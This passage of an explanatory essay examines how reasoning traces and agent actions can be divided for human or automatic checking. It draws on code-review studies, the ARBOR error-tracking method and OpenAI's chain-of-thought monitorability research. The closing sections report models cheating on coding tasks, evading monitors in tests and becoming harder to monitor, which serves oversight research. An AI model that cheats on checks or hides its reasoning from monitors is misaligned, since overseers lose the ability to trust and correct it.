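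These two studies measured comprehension of correct proofs, so they don't show how many errors the students would have missed. They do suggest an experiment that keeps reading time equal and compares having the model spell out every connection with having the reader state each connection before seeing it.

### When a machine checks every inference

Fully formal proof is at the far end of the scale. The author writes the proof in a language that a computer can check. A program called a proof assistant accepts it only if every inference follows from the permitted rules, so readers no longer have to look for a bad inference.

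In *The De Bruijn Factor* (2000), Freek Wiedijk compared formal proofs with ordinary versions of the same mathematics and found the formal text only about four times as long. He compressed both files first so that long names and repeated phrases would count for less. This ratio covers only what people write, and one written command can make the proof-checking program carry out many inferences. A version that displayed all of them would be far longer and almost useless to a human reader.

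Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, shows why someone might accept the extra work. After years of checking, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not verify all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that took more than a decade and completed a formal proof in 2014.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what she meant, because a proof assistant could verify every calculation in the boxed tiles example and still accept an answer to the wrong question. Much of what models reason about, such as whether a supplier's email is worth sending, also has no agreed formal statement.

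### How much code to review at once

A common guideline for programmers is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, and rests largely on its 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes. But nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so the study can't show what share of them reviewers found, and smaller changes may have had more defects per line to begin with.

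Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk estimated that share in a peer-reviewed 2009 study, using records from developers who reviewed their own programs and logged the defects that turned up later. Reviewers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code, and slower reading was associated with better detection even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. However, this result is about reading speed rather than step size, and people checking their own work may miss different errors than people checking someone else's.

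Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli (2019) planted defects in real code and had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small change and two larger ones. The reviewers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. Those with more working memory were better at finding defects that involved several parts of the code, but hardly any better at finding other kinds. Defects that involve several parts of the code resemble errors in model traces that a reader can see only by comparing distant steps.

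The small change was different code from the larger ones, so it may have been easier to review for reasons other than its size. Marco di Biase and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of size by having 28 developers review the same work either as one large change or as several smaller ones, each with a single purpose. Splitting the work did not significantly change how many defects the reviewers found, but it reduced the number of false positives they reported. Reviewers of the smaller changes also looked up more of the surrounding code, probably because they saw less context in each piece.

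With only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in detection. The drop in false alarms is useful in itself and matches the earlier result for language-model checkers that reviewed fewer actions at once.

None of these studies found a size at which reviewers suddenly began to catch defects. Only di Biase and colleagues divided the same work in different ways, and they compared just two versions, which is too few to show the shape of the relationship between size and defect detection or whether an intermediate size is best.

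Code reviewers can also run the program, ask the author what a line is for, and send back a change that is too large. A person reading a model's reasoning may lack these options. Programmers writing by hand seldom submit thousands of lines in an afternoon, but a model can produce that much on demand. At 200 paragraphs an hour, an average MiniMax-M2 trace of 431 paragraphs would take more than two hours to check.

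## Long traces and agents in current use

The time a person needs to check a current trace depends heavily on the question, and a single answer can take tens of thousands of tokens. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured traces from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The median trace was 1,083 tokens long on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, the median was about 3,700 to 3,900 tokens, even though the prompt asked for concise reasoning. In separate runs without that request, 19% of the GPQA traces were still unfinished at 8,192 tokens.

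To turn these lengths into reading times, we assume that a token is three quarters of a word and that a person reads 240 words, or 320 tokens, a minute. We also assume that checking the reasoning takes four times as long as just reading it. These are round figures for ordinary prose, and formulas or code would probably take longer.

| Trace | Tokens | Reading once | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median MMLU-Pro question | 1,083 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
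| Median GPQA question, concise prompt | 3,800 | 12 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Length that 19% of GPQA traces exceeded | 8,192 | 26 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| A very long answer | 30,000 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |

The times in the table don't depend on how the trace is divided into steps, but the total time a reader spends orienting herself does. At 20 tokens per sentence, the 3,800-token trace has 190 sentences. If she judges each sentence separately and takes 10 seconds to orient herself each time, as in the earlier calculation, orientation adds about 32 minutes. If she judges 100-token paragraphs instead, it adds about six minutes.

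Many products avoid the problem by showing a summary. A reader can finish a 200-word summary of the same trace in under a minute, but if it has ten sentences, each replaces about 285 words of reasoning. It isn't always clear which models show more than a summary. Belkhiter and colleagues listed Claude 3.7 among those that show only summaries, while OpenAI counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the non-OpenAI models that give access to the full chain of thought.

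### What counts as a step for an agent

An agent is a model that acts through software, for instance by searching the web or editing files. Each instruction it sends to the software is a tool call. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a cat sitter for next weekend who can give the cat its pills. Her unit of checking could be any of these:

| Unit | Example |
|---|---|
| Subtask | Draw up a shortlist of three sitters |
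| Tool call | Open one sitter's profile |
| Sentence | "She has five stars, so she can probably give pills." |

The tool call looks harmless and the shortlist looks finished, so only the sentence, the smallest unit, shows that the agent guessed. If the agent had instead forgotten about the pills, no sentence would mention them, and she would have to compare the shortlist, the largest unit, with her request. The tool call is the least informative of the three in this example, even though it is the natural place to pause because the agent acts on the world and gets new information there.

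Agents also work faster than people can read. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports two of OpenAI's own examples. The company says its GPT-6 Astra model spent 5 minutes 27 seconds on cat-sitter research that takes a person 30 minutes, and 2 minutes 51 seconds on a job search that takes a person five hours. At 240 words a minute, someone watching the job search live could read about 680 words before it ended. If she waited until the agent had finished, she could read for more than four hours and still save time. Reviewing a finished task therefore allows much smaller steps than approving each action as it happens, but it comes too late to stop a harmful action.

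Many controls on AI assistants judge one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it. This works less well when a model acts by itself for hours or days, because a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user didn't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this in July 2026. During limited internal use of a long-running model, it saw failures of kinds its existing tests had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it took several measures, which included monitoring the whole sequence of actions and letting users see and control more of what the model was doing. At least one developer therefore found that, for this kind of agent, it needed to check sequences of actions as well as single ones.

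The same need appears in reasoning without tools. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts faulty reasoning into nine types. Three are errors in understanding the question, such as dropping one of its conditions. Three are errors in the reasoning itself, namely fallacies, miscalculations and contradictions between steps. The other three concern the whole trace, which can loop, wander from its goal or reach a conclusion too early. A reader could usually judge a fallacy or a miscalculation from the step alone, but for the other seven types she also needs the question or other steps.

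### Failures that depend on earlier steps

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that keeps track of those other steps. In one of its logic puzzles, about who lives in which house, the model splits the problem into two cases at step 66 and derives a result at step 68. At step 86 it abandons the second case, which could still have led to the solution. Steps 87 and 88 derive the result of step 68 again in different words. Step 90 contradicts the assumption that defines the first case. A process reward model did not flag this contradiction, but it did flag step 112, where the model correctly gave up the first case.

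A person shown only step 90 would probably also have missed the contradiction, because step 90 violates an assumption made 24 steps earlier. Splitting step 90 into smaller pieces would not have shown them that assumption.

ARBOR works in three stages. First, a language model labels what each step does, such as deriving a result, assuming something, checking a result or rejecting a case. It also rewrites the content in a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same claim. Next, an ordinary program attaches the step to a tree of everything established so far. Finally, the program uses fixed rules to compare the step with the tree. It marks the step as a repetition if the tree already holds the result, and as an unsupported deduction if the results on that branch don't permit it. Because the tasks are puzzles with computable solutions, the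 program can also work out whether an abandoned branch could still have succeeded.

Li and colleagues applied this to 11,718 traces in which Qwen3-8B solved logic puzzles, combined four numbers to make 24, or planned sequences of actions. When the model derived a result again, the original derivation was typically 29 steps earlier in the logic puzzles, 55 in the planning tasks and 70 in the number game. A reader who sees a few sentences at a time has little chance of noticing the repetition.

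Traces in which the model re-derived a result were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length on the same task. Abandoning a workable branch didn't change the odds of a wrong answer much either, though the model typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all. Drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from earlier results nearly tripled those odds, and the model's own checks caught this in fewer than a third of cases. Readers complain about repetition in long traces, but they can safely skim most of it and would do better to spend the time checking what each new claim relies on.

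Four researchers in language processing then reviewed 422 cards, each showing a flagged step in context, and judged whether the step was the stated failure.

| Failure | Confirmed when ARBOR flagged it | Confirmed for the best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 64% | 62% |
| Abandoning a workable approach | 32% | 27% |
| Continuing after a correct solution | 77% | 11% |
| Unsupported deduction | 78% | 11% |

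The simpler methods look only at the text of a step or its neighbors, for example at similar wording or at words like "alternatively". The comparison on unsupported deductions is somewhat unfair to them, because the process reward model and the confidence score had to flag the lowest-scoring steps of every trace, including traces with nothing wrong. That alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. ARBOR also did poorly on abandoned approaches, where the experts rejected two thirds of what it flagged.

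The cards also give a little direct evidence about human readers. On 11 cards about abandoned approaches, the experts couldn't tell from the text whether the approach might still have worked. When the researchers showed them the chain of earlier results leading to that point and the program's verdict, they settled nine of the 11 and agreed with the program on seven. Eleven cards is a very small sample, and seeing the verdict may have swayed the experts. Still, they needed more context for the step, and dividing the trace differently would not have supplied it.

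The researchers used 120 traces with labels for every step to build and test the labeling stage. The traces contain 46,984 steps, or about 390 each, but this average may not be typical because the researchers chose traces to cover a range of lengths and outcomes. At 15 seconds per step, a person would need more than an hour and a half to check one trace. At the PRM800K labeler's rate of 40 seconds per verdict, it would take over four hours.

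ARBOR can't yet do this work for her on most tasks, because it needs a question with a checkable answer and a limited set of possible moves. A program can compute whether a number puzzle is still solvable, for example, but not whether a search for a cat sitter is still on course. Li and colleagues exclude open-ended reasoning, mathematical proof and the work of agents, and they developed ARBOR on one family of models.

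### Errors after a correct answer

About 18% of the failing traces in that study contained a complete correct solution at some point. A reader who stops at that solution will approve the trace, even though the model went on to give a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem mainly in models that reason about images. They cut each trace at its line breaks. Before the first piece and after each one, they added a fixed sentence that made the model answer immediately. This showed when the model could first give the correct answer and whether it kept that answer. They use "harmful overthinking" for cases where a model that could have answered correctly ends up with a wrong answer, and "verbose overthinking" for cases where the extra reasoning doesn't change the answer.

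Stopping each trace at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average. On MathVision, a hard set of visual mathematics problems, the model R1-VL wrote an average of 45 pieces per trace but would have stopped after an average of 25. Nobody could use this method in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. Ordinary early stopping shortened traces and cut verbose overthinking by up to half, but didn't reduce harmful overthinking.

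The gain probably exaggerates how often models really had the answer, because this test would count the first lucky guess as reaching it. Someone who guesses afresh among four options five times will be right at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options (24% against 11%), whereas guessing would make it less common there. That is a good argument against guessing as the main explanation, but some answers to the multiple-choice questions may still have been lucky guesses, and the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

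The researchers then examined 4,842 traces that had gone from right to wrong. Most of the errors came from faulty logic or from reinterpreting the image, and only a small fraction from miscalculation, so splitting the arithmetic more finely would have exposed few of them. To catch the visual errors, a reader would need the image next to the text. To catch the rest, she needs to notice when the model abandons a conclusion and check whether the trace justifies the change. Software could mark the lines where the forced answer changes, even without knowing the correct answer, and she could read closely around them.

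### Comparing many traces

A reader can't tell from one trace how a model usually reasons about a question. An exploratory project generated about 1,000 traces for each of several short puzzles and grouped the pieces that meant the same thing, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Each trace became a path through a map of these groups.

The researchers wrote rules for cutting the text into chunks smaller than sentences, because one sentence can combine several ideas and then fit no group well. Each chunk might contain one fact, one algebraic move, one check of a condition or a restatement of part of the question. To test the map, they used it to predict how often the model would answer correctly after a given beginning. The predictions were about equally good with chunks and with whole sentences, though the finer cutting might matter more to a person who has to judge each piece.

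Grouping also created a drift problem. An early version of the software joined any two pieces that were similar enough, so long series of small differences produced groups whose first and last members had little in common. The researchers fixed this by comparing each new piece with the whole group.

They also made a much coarser map, with one unit for each strategy. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It either converted the number to decimal or converted each digit to binary separately. A few large units were enough to show that many traces switched back and forth between the two.

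### Automatic readers of the chain of thought

In practice, software does much of the reading. In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behavior. The monitor in these tests is another language model, so the results describe an automatic checker. The evaluations are of three kinds:

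- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the checker can tell from the reasoning why the model's behavior changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions. Human experts list these, and the checker has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask whether the checker can predict it.

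The checker did much better in almost every setting when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. It also did better with longer chains. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power this way and may be slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

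This fits the idea that reasoning in smaller steps is easier to oversee, since a smaller model has to write down more of its reasoning. But longer chains don't always have smaller steps, and the tests didn't separate the effects of length and step size.

The results also do not carry over directly to people. The reader with 1,000 seconds would get through about 5,300 tokens at full reading speed and about 1,300 if she checked them. Text beyond that may not help her at all, even if it helps the automated checker. The task also differs from finding a mathematical error, which requires working out whether a claim is true, whereas a single revealing sentence can be enough to show that a model used a hint. OpenAI does not report how often human readers would have succeeded at these tests, at any step size.

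In another of OpenAI's experiments, researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the checker the new reasoning as well. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short, but the improvement was smaller when the checker saw only the model's reply to the follow-up. This suggests that a person could ask a model to expand one doubtful step instead of requiring every step to be small. OpenAI calls its findings preliminary, and the expansion could still be a reconstruction rather than the model's original reasoning.

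In 2025 OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In September 2026 it reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. It found Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "across most output token lengths", as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. This suggests that shorter traces do not fully explain the decrease, so asking for longer ones might not reverse it. OpenAI adds that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

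These statements concern automatic checkers and don't mention step size. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can more often solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. They attribute the loss of transparency partly to greater ability, but also to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. If they are right, written steps are getting larger, so even if a reader divides the text as finely as before, each piece will leave out more of the reasoning.
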